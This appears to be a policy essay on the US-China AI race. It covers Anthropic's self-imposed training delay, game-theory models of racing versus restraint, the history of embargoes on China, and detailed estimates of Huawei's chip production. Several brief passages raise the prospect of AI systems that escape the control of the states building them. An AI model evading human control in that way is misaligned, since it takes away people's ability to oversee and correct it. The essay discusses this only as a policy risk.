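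Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company may not use it to work on future models, except for safety research. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If every leading American company did the same, they would use up between a tenth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. If only Anthropic does it, the lead may not shrink, because its American competitors can carry on.

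Amodei also asks Congress to pass three export-control bills. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports them and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

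### Stop treating AI as a race

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic makes the race worse. The company tries to stay near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices, but its progress gives them a reason to move faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a similar charge against governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, each month gained does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, and asks whether deregulation would solve them.

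The case for loosening AI rules to stay ahead of China holds only if a lead would last, safety rules seriously slow innovation, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Research on environmental regulation generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and some rules have encouraged innovation. Weaker oversight would also make cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone, so if each country deregulates out of fear of the other, both become less safe.

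The evidence for the first two points is limited. Test scores can converge while one country stays ahead on the hardest tasks, and a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI soon starts improving itself quickly. The research on environmental rules may apply to safety tests or disclosure requirements, but it is less relevant to a compulsory waiting period, which is meant to slow companies down.

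Abiri draws on earlier critiques of the race narrative, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Abiri notes that even critics accept that perceived competition shapes policy. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may then respond. Abiri also argues that talk of a race helps companies escape oversight and gives politicians a simple story. Those benefits are a reason to examine their claims about China, though the claims may still be true.

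Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether the pressure to race is as strong as people suppose. She points out that four of the people who appear to be giving in to that pressure also say AI poses a huge, imminent risk.

Beijing treated Amodei's September essay as part of American strategy. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. A *Global Times* commentary said the plan was meant to "exclude China from the global Al governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

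The charge of exclusion is only partly fair. Amodei's plan includes talks with China, but democracies could settle their own standards first and leave China to join rules it had not helped to write. Xiang's description is accurate, because Amodei openly asks for both cooperation and export controls, which are compatible in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles during the Cold War, a precedent Amodei mentions. But their arsenals were roughly equal by then, whereas Amodei wants to negotiate while the American lead grows.

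Amodei's language may not help either. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". Falcucci would start from the dangers both countries face.

### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make this disagreement more precise. Suppose the United States and China must each choose to hold back or race. The table shows each country's score for each result, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first.

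| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the United States holds back | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Only China holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they held back. Promises do not help, because each country gains by breaking them. An agreement works only if it penalizes cheating or makes it impossible.

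In the assurance game, each country prefers joint restraint to winning the race. The United States does best by holding back if China does and racing if China races, so trustworthy information about China's plans could be enough to change what the United States does.

In the assurance game, holding back is Washington's better choice only if China is likely enough to hold back too. If the scores measure value and *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one half. But if being overtaken is a catastrophe, with a score of −4 instead of 1, *p* must be above six sevenths, or about 86 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

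### Which game each side has in mind

Bessent's claim that China won't pause fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because in each the best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since it suggests that winning is better than joint restraint. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter implies that being overtaken would be a catastrophe, so even in an assurance game he would need to be nearly certain that China would hold back before doing so himself.

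Amodei thinks the payoffs depend on the size of the slowdown. If the United States slows down by less than its lead, it can still finish ahead of a racing China, and with safer models. Holding back alone is then better for the United States than both countries racing, unlike in either column of the table. He sees a broad global limit as a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain so much by cheating. His narrower agreements are meant to cover areas where cheating would gain less. Export controls give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they may also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win.

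Abiri's argument applies even if China does not limit its AI. If technological leads disappear within months and good rules have few drawbacks, a country benefits from regulating its own AI even when its rival does not. Falcucci's appeal to shared dangers fits the assurance game better, as does Beijing's complaint about exclusion, if we take it at face value.

### What evidence would tell the games apart

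Beijing's official statements of interest in shared rules are weak evidence that it would rather hold back than win. A country that is behind benefits from a joint limit in either game, because the limit stops the leader from pulling further ahead. Accepting inspections would not prove this either, since both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race in both games.

A country that believes its rival is holding back and thinks it could cheat unnoticed would speed up in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back too in an assurance game. Observing that choice would be more informative, but the United States has not slowed down, so nobody has seen how China would respond.

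American companies offer a small comparison of how rivals respond to restraint. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI said it would admit independent evaluators too. But admitting evaluators burdens a company far less than a delay does. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the September call for a slower pace, yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases do not show how fast a company is training its next model, and Anthropic announced its own delay only on 30 November, so it is too early to say whether competitors will match it.

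Evidence about what the winner would gain also matters. Bauschard asks whether an AI lead could overcome the other side's defences, whether the leader could use it at scale, and whether it would outlast the next model release. If the answer is usually no, winning is worth less and joint restraint looks better. Winning is also worth less if the winner might lose control of its own systems. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of this danger but, when discussing China, assumes that AI will obey the state that builds it.

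More incidents like the one at Hugging Face could therefore move both countries towards an assurance game, but only if their governments took the danger seriously. On 14 September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A government that sees no danger in winning will race even if its rival would have held back, and a rival that expects this will race too.

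## What earlier technology embargoes achieved

Amodei's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work depends on withholding technology to keep China behind for years. Governments have withheld technology from China several times since 1950, with results ranging from slightly more expensive imports to a lag of about three decades.

### The China differential

In December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the United States cut off almost all trade with China. Its allies restricted trade less. Fifteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany, agreed through a committee called CHINCOM which goods to keep from China. Their list was longer than the one they applied to the Soviet bloc, and the extra restrictions became known as the China differential.

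China got many of the extra goods anyway by buying them through third countries at a premium, as the CIA's secret memorandum *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes. China also had to import crude oil overland, because the rules barred ships from non-communist countries from carrying it. The agency estimated that ending the differential would save China about $35 million a year. That equals about 9 percent of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956, so the differential worked more like a modest tax than a ban.

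China also retaliated by withholding coal and iron ore from Japan to press Tokyo to drop the controls, and it bought rubber in more expensive markets outside CHINCOM.

The allies broke with the United States largely because their companies wanted to trade with China. From 1954, pressure for looser rules grew in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. CHINCOM allowed exceptions, and in 1956 its members used them to sell China $79 million of restricted goods. *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (The Press, 1957) reports that in April 1957 the United States offered to ease the allied list while keeping its own embargo. The offer did not satisfy Britain. The newspaper report *Trade with China* quotes a Foreign Office minister telling Parliament in May, "We are not going to fritter about with this problem." On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would apply the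 same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. He expected most of the allies to follow, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament.

The American embargo continued, but the CIA noted that China could buy almost every American product elsewhere. The agency thought the embargo's main effect was to close the American market to Chinese exports. Britain's decision ended the controls that several allies had come to regard as unjustified, but goods on the Soviet list remained under embargo for China too.

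### The Soviet withdrawal of nuclear help

The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme for years before trying to hold it back. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes six agreements, signed between 1954 and 1958, that covered everything from uranium mining to test explosions. Soviet specialists helped build a research reactor, design plants and train Chinese engineers. In October 1957 Moscow also promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

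Relations soured in 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. Moscow suspended delivery of the model bomb in June 1959, and by late August 1960 all its nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Moscow had promised help with 30 industrial projects. Nine were complete by then, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

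China responded by concentrating its resources. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai announced a plan to develop a bomb within eight years. He told the responsible ministry to cut less urgent programmes and called on every sector of the economy to help. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, more than two years ahead of that target and four years after the last Soviet specialists left. It tested a hydrogen bomb in December 1966 and another in June 1967. Zhang (2024) notes in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that none of the other four original nuclear powers moved so quickly from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

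China continued on its own for the last few years before its tests of 1964 and 1967 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but Shen and Xia conclude that it could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that no other country would have given the same help. They think the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed the programme considerably. It may also have strengthened Mao's determination to finish it. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat who served in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow with no leverage.

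### Intel's processors and China's supercomputers

In August 2014 the US government told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it applied and the government refused. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, citing nuclear research. One of them housed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, which ran on Intel chips.

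In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed and made in China. It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, points out that TaihuLight was already due to get Chinese chips, so the export control probably did not affect its schedule, and the machine is weak evidence that the control backfired. The same Chinese research centre had built a smaller computer with an earlier version of the processor in 2011.

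The refusal did delay the planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. Feldman estimates that newer Intel chips would have brought it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was running. Instead, China's National University of Defense Technology replaced Intel's accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculating, with its own design. WikiChip, a reference site on processors, says the university was planning this chip before the ban.

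According to Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the ranking of the fastest machines, the replacement accelerator took about two years and performed about as well as Intel's accelerator at the time (quoted in HPCwire, 2017). The university had hoped to install it by 2016, but did not expect the full upgrade to work until November 2017. The upgraded machine still used 35,584 Intel central processors. The refusal therefore delayed one Chinese computer by a year or two and ended China's reliance on American suppliers for only one of that computer's main parts.

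TaihuLight cost about $270 million, including the building, research and software, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is not an extravagant price for the world's fastest computer. But its slow memory made it harder to use than its speed suggests. Dongarra reports in *International HPC Activities* that it reached only 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak on a test that depends heavily on memory. Programs also ran poorly until engineers rewrote them. Ten people worked on one atmospheric model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000.

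American government experts were still impressed. *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), the report of a meeting held by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, called TaihuLight "not a stunt". Chinese teams supplied three of that year's six finalists for a leading supercomputing prize. TaihuLight's processors used 28-nanometre technology that was already several years old, so China had reached first place without the most advanced manufacturing. TaihuLight held that place until June 2018, when an American machine overtook it, according to Lafayette's *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*.

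### Jet engines

China has had more foreign help with jet engines than with supercomputer chips, and has taken far longer to catch up. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine for military aircraft. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that production was supposed to start within about ten years. The Chinese line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013.

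Western countries imposed arms embargoes after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, though Britain let exports of the Spey jet engine continue for a time. China then turned to Russia, which sold it finished engines and fighter assembly lines and sent experts to work in its factories. Chinese engineers copied Russian technology to develop the WS-10 engine. In the late 1990s they began work on the more powerful WS-15, which first flew on China's J-20 stealth fighter in 2022.

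By then China had spent billions of dollars, but its engines lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones. Holderness and colleagues put the historical lag at roughly 30 years, and at closer to 15 for ship turbines, which use similar but simpler technology. Chinese factories still imported their most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. These comparisons date from the early 2020s, and the gap may have narrowed since the WS-15 began flying.

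In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2018) attribute such lags to the growing complexity of weapons. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Copying a modern fighter is much harder, even for a country with the plans, because so many parts must work together precisely. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in an engine can cause a stall, according to their Washington Post article *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019).

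Plans also leave things out, because engineers do not write down everything they know. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, after the people who had made it retired or moved on. Recovering the method took more than a decade and $69 million. Former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted in War on the Rocks, wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Gilli and Gilli accept that stolen information can help a country that has only one or a few problems left to solve.

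The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China is still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth aircraft. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may matter little, because a stealth aircraft has to evade enemy radar and a tiny flaw can make it detectable.

China's 30-year lag in engines is weaker evidence that embargoes work than it seems. China struggled for decades to make an engine that Rolls-Royce had willingly sold it, so much of the lag would probably have existed without an embargo.

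### What patents show about recent American controls

Four cases cannot show what China would have done without the restrictions. Economists try to estimate this by comparing many technologies at once. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in patent applications after American restrictions in the affected fields with the change in other fields. For example, if American applications fell by 30 percent in the restricted fields and by 10 percent elsewhere, the method would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the restrictions.

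The study found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to unaffected fields. Applications in China by inventors from China or other countries did not fall significantly, but Chinese applicants filed fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that Chinese technology companies that had focused on the American market had less reason to innovate once that market shrank.

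These results suggest that the restrictions reduced the flow of American technology into China without an obvious loss of Chinese invention at home. But the number of patents is a poor measure of their quality. The method also depends on the assumption that restricted and unrestricted fields would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is doubtful if Beijing gave extra money to the fields that Washington restricted, because the money could have hidden a real loss. And since the study compares fields, it doesn't show how companies on the Entity List fared. Huawei could have innovated less while its Chinese competitors innovated more, without changing the total.

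### When denial lasts

The four cases differ in how many other suppliers China could turn to, how much of the know-how was unwritten, and how many units it needed.

| What China lost | Other sources | Unwritten know-how | Units needed | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western goods | many | little, for finished goods | many | short, at higher prices |
| Soviet nuclear help | none | much, but partly taught already | a few | about 5 years |
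| Intel accelerators | Chinese designers already at work | some | tens of thousands | about 2 years |
| Western jet engines | Russia | very much | hundreds, all reliable | decades |

For EUV machines, China is in a worse position than the target of any of these embargoes except the nuclear one, because ASML has no competitor. Far fewer countries must cooperate than in CHINCOM, which makes agreement easier but each member more important. When Britain relaxed its controls in 1957, China gained easier access to goods it could often get elsewhere. If the Netherlands allowed EUV sales, China would gain a machine it cannot buy from anyone else.

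British companies pressed for looser restrictions because they were losing business. Memory makers and toolmakers have less reason to do so while they can sell to other customers what they cannot sell to China. Finished AI chips are closer to the supercomputer case, because Huawei already offers a weaker substitute.

Know-how is harder to judge, because designing a chip and manufacturing it are different skills. TaihuLight showed a decade ago that Chinese engineers could design competitive processors. Manufacturing the newest generations of chips is more like making jet engines, because much of the skill comes from running the machines and correcting small errors. As in the nuclear case, China was taught a good deal before it lost access, since foreign toolmakers helped its factories run advanced production lines until October 2022. This suggests that China can keep improving methods it had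 already begun to learn, such as multi-patterning with DUV machines. EUV should take longer, because no Chinese factory has had an EUV machine from ASML to practise on.

Chipmakers have one advantage over engine makers, because a foundry can test its chips, throw away the faulty ones and sell the rest. An air force can't replace an engine that fails in flight, and The Diplomat article notes that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. A Chinese foundry can therefore supply useful AI chips long before it masters the process, if someone pays for the faulty chips.

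Quantity matters because a government can pay almost any price for a small number of units. China needed only a few bombs to become a nuclear power, and TaihuLight used 40,960 processors. Large AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and need to replace them when better ones appear. Unlike an aircraft designer with weak engines, they can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but this takes more electricity, memory and programming. A state laboratory can assign ten people to rewrite one program, while a company with thousands of customers has to keep changing its software as competitors use chips their programmers already know.

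Beijing can ease this problem by subsidising Chinese chips and keeping foreign ones out, so that Chinese chips need not match Nvidia's price at home, but they would have to compete on price abroad. Restrictions are therefore more likely to limit how many customers Chinese AI companies can serve than to keep the Chinese government from having a few very large systems.

Chip technology also advances faster than nuclear weapons technology did. A bomb built to a 1951 design still works, but the fastest computer of 2016 was overtaken within two years. If embargoes put Chinese chipmakers five years behind TSMC and they then improve at the same rate, they will still be five years behind a decade later. They will catch up only if they improve faster or if progress at the frontier slows.

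## How far China can make its own AI chips

Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese AI chip designers produce, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 its output will equal less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Both companies' suppliers are expanding, but Huawei's lack the best chipmaking machines.

### Chips multiplied by performance

A chip designer's total output of computing power is the number of chips it produces multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI measures performance in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

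| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | just under 4% |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its average chip is 15 percent as powerful, so the combined computing power of its chips is just under 4 percent as great. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty goes up to 6 percent. These figures compare theoretical peak speeds, and the gap in practice is probably wider because Huawei's software leaves more of that speed unused.

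Huawei cannot yet make this many chips from Chinese parts alone. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM, which Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls took effect or have smuggled in since. The other 750,000 will use slower memory that China can make in quantity. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

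### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and relies on repeated exposure with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, a technique called multi-patterning. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chip.

Industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the advanced chips that foundries make with these older machines work, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At a 40 percent yield, a foundry has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to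 increase density by about 20 percent.

Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has an average of *D* defects per square millimetre, scattered at random, the share of chips of area *A* without a defect is e^(−*DA*). Epoch AI's example is a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a 12 percent yield.

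This is probably why Huawei has switched to smaller pieces of silicon. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, but it leaves less room for transistors.

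China has also started to build its own DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that limited production of immersion machines, the more advanced kind, had begun by July 2026. Huawei coordinates the effort, and SMIC is testing a machine. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China may therefore struggle to build many more until it can make equivalent lenses.

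A Chinese EUV machine is further away. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* The machine produces EUV light but has not made commercially viable chips. Officials reportedly want working chips between 2028 and 2030.

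In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex promised to commercialise an EUV light source within three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

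### How full SMIC's factories are

SMIC ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. An analyst told The Straits Times that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese AI chips.

The figure showing that SMIC's factories are full covers all its production, including chips for cars and household electronics, so it is not proof that SMIC is the main cause of those waits. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC's co-chief executive said in August that the company's growth in AI orders came mostly from supporting parts, such as power-management chips.

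SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. If those forecasts are roughly right, memory is a bigger constraint on Huawei than processors.

### Why memory is the tightest constraint

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to supply the HBM that Huawei can no longer buy abroad. It has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

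In October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of the next generation, HBM3E. Its yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like HBM3, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive.

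HBM is difficult to make because one bad layer or connection can spoil a whole stack. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of working, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54 percent of 12-layer stacks would. CXMT also has to make the signal-routing chip at the bottom of the stack. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria expects a lack of advanced equipment to keep holding the company back.

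CXMT is much stronger in ordinary memory. Its share of worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its large profits can pay for more factories. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

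Epoch AI estimates what this growth would achieve if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. It multiplies Nvidia's lead in usable HBM by its lead in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028 the memory lead falls to 11 times, but the lead per gigabyte rises to about nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. Huawei's weaker processors would offset much of its gain from having more memory.

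### Huawei's plans for better chips

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next generation of chips. The table compares Huawei's planned chips with Nvidia's best current chip, the B300, and its successor, Rubin. Speeds are for calculations with four-bit numbers, which save time and memory but lose some precision.

| Chip | Due | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
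|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | on sale | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 22 |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that the 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned. If Huawei meets the new date, Rubin's lead will shrink to about nine times, still wider than the B300's lead today. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

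Because SMIC can barely shrink its circuits further, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Export controls mostly do not cover the necessary tools, so China can import many of them. But stacking lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because both layers must work. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 70 percent of single chips work, so about half of the two-layer stacks would. For an 800-square-millimetre AI chip, only about 1 percent of stacks would work. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

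### What large clusters can make up for

Huawei can also compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, more than five times the 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable system. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, estimated in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025. At that ratio, 384 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 96 Nvidia chips, so the CloudMatrix is more powerful on paper than Nvidia's 72-chip system.

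It also costs about $8 million, which smaller Chinese developers cannot afford. Power consumption is another weakness of Huawei's largest systems, according to IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. The extra chips and the switches and optical links that connect them all need electricity. China has plenty of energy, so its shortage of chips is probably the more serious limit.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for Ascend 950DT chips and can in theory connect 8,192 of them. The version Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full systems if none were used for anything else. McGuire concluded that Huawei could not make enough systems to catch up, even if it could connect its chips without losing any performance.

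The assumption is generous because data travelling between distant chips in an 8,192-chip SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested, while every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip system can exchange data with every other at full speed. Programmers can reduce congestion in the SuperPoD by keeping the heaviest exchanges between neighbouring chips, but some tasks are easier to divide this way than others.

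### Running models and training them

Unreliable software and slow connections between chips are a bigger problem for training a frontier model than for running a finished one. Training needs tens of thousands of chips to work on one calculation and keep exchanging results, whereas a company can run a finished model on many small groups of chips, each serving different users.

Chinese chips are already useful for running models. The Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026, is designed to process a user's prompt, which depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does. Memory bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed for writing answers. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculating speed per dollar. An analyst told the state-run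 Global Times that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of the work of running existing models.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 and took 28 percent of the Chinese market, while Nvidia took 34 percent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Chinese companies dominate sales of specialised chips, which customers often use to run models. But Li (2026) reported in July that Nvidia still leads in training the largest models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

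Software is a large part of the reason. Developers have spent years improving programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that even on the same Nvidia hardware, one program for running models produced almost five times as much text per second as another.

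The software gap may be easier to close than the manufacturing gap. As more developers use Ascend chips, they will find more faults in CANN, and the chip shortage gives them a reason to help fix those faults. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's chip division says leading laboratories have become less dependent on CUDA in the past 18 months. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training models on the 950DT in 2027. If they succeed with large models, software will no longer be a good reason to expect China to stay behind, though chips will still be scarce.

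### Why forecasts for 2028 differ

The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

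Both could be right, because UBS forecasts Chinese companies' share of the Chinese market, while McGuire compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output. Suppose Chinese companies sell 40 chips in China and foreign companies sell 60. If foreign sales fall to four and Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises from 40 to 91 percent, even though China gets fewer chips. American controls and Beijing's own limits on imports both raise the share by reducing foreign sales.

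McGuire assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He called these assumptions very aggressive, and the Commerce Department had said Huawei could make only 200,000 in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates Huawei made 800,000 that year, though many contained foreign parts. McGuire's estimate of Huawei's share in 2026 also matches Epoch AI's. People who expected Huawei to make very few chips were wrong, but the gap in computing power stayed wide because Nvidia also grew.

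Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is even lower than McGuire's for 2027. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, it will produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The forecast leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei may use slower memory again, since its planned 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. A million 960PRs would add roughly another million H100-equivalents and raise Huawei's output to about 2 percent of Nvidia's.

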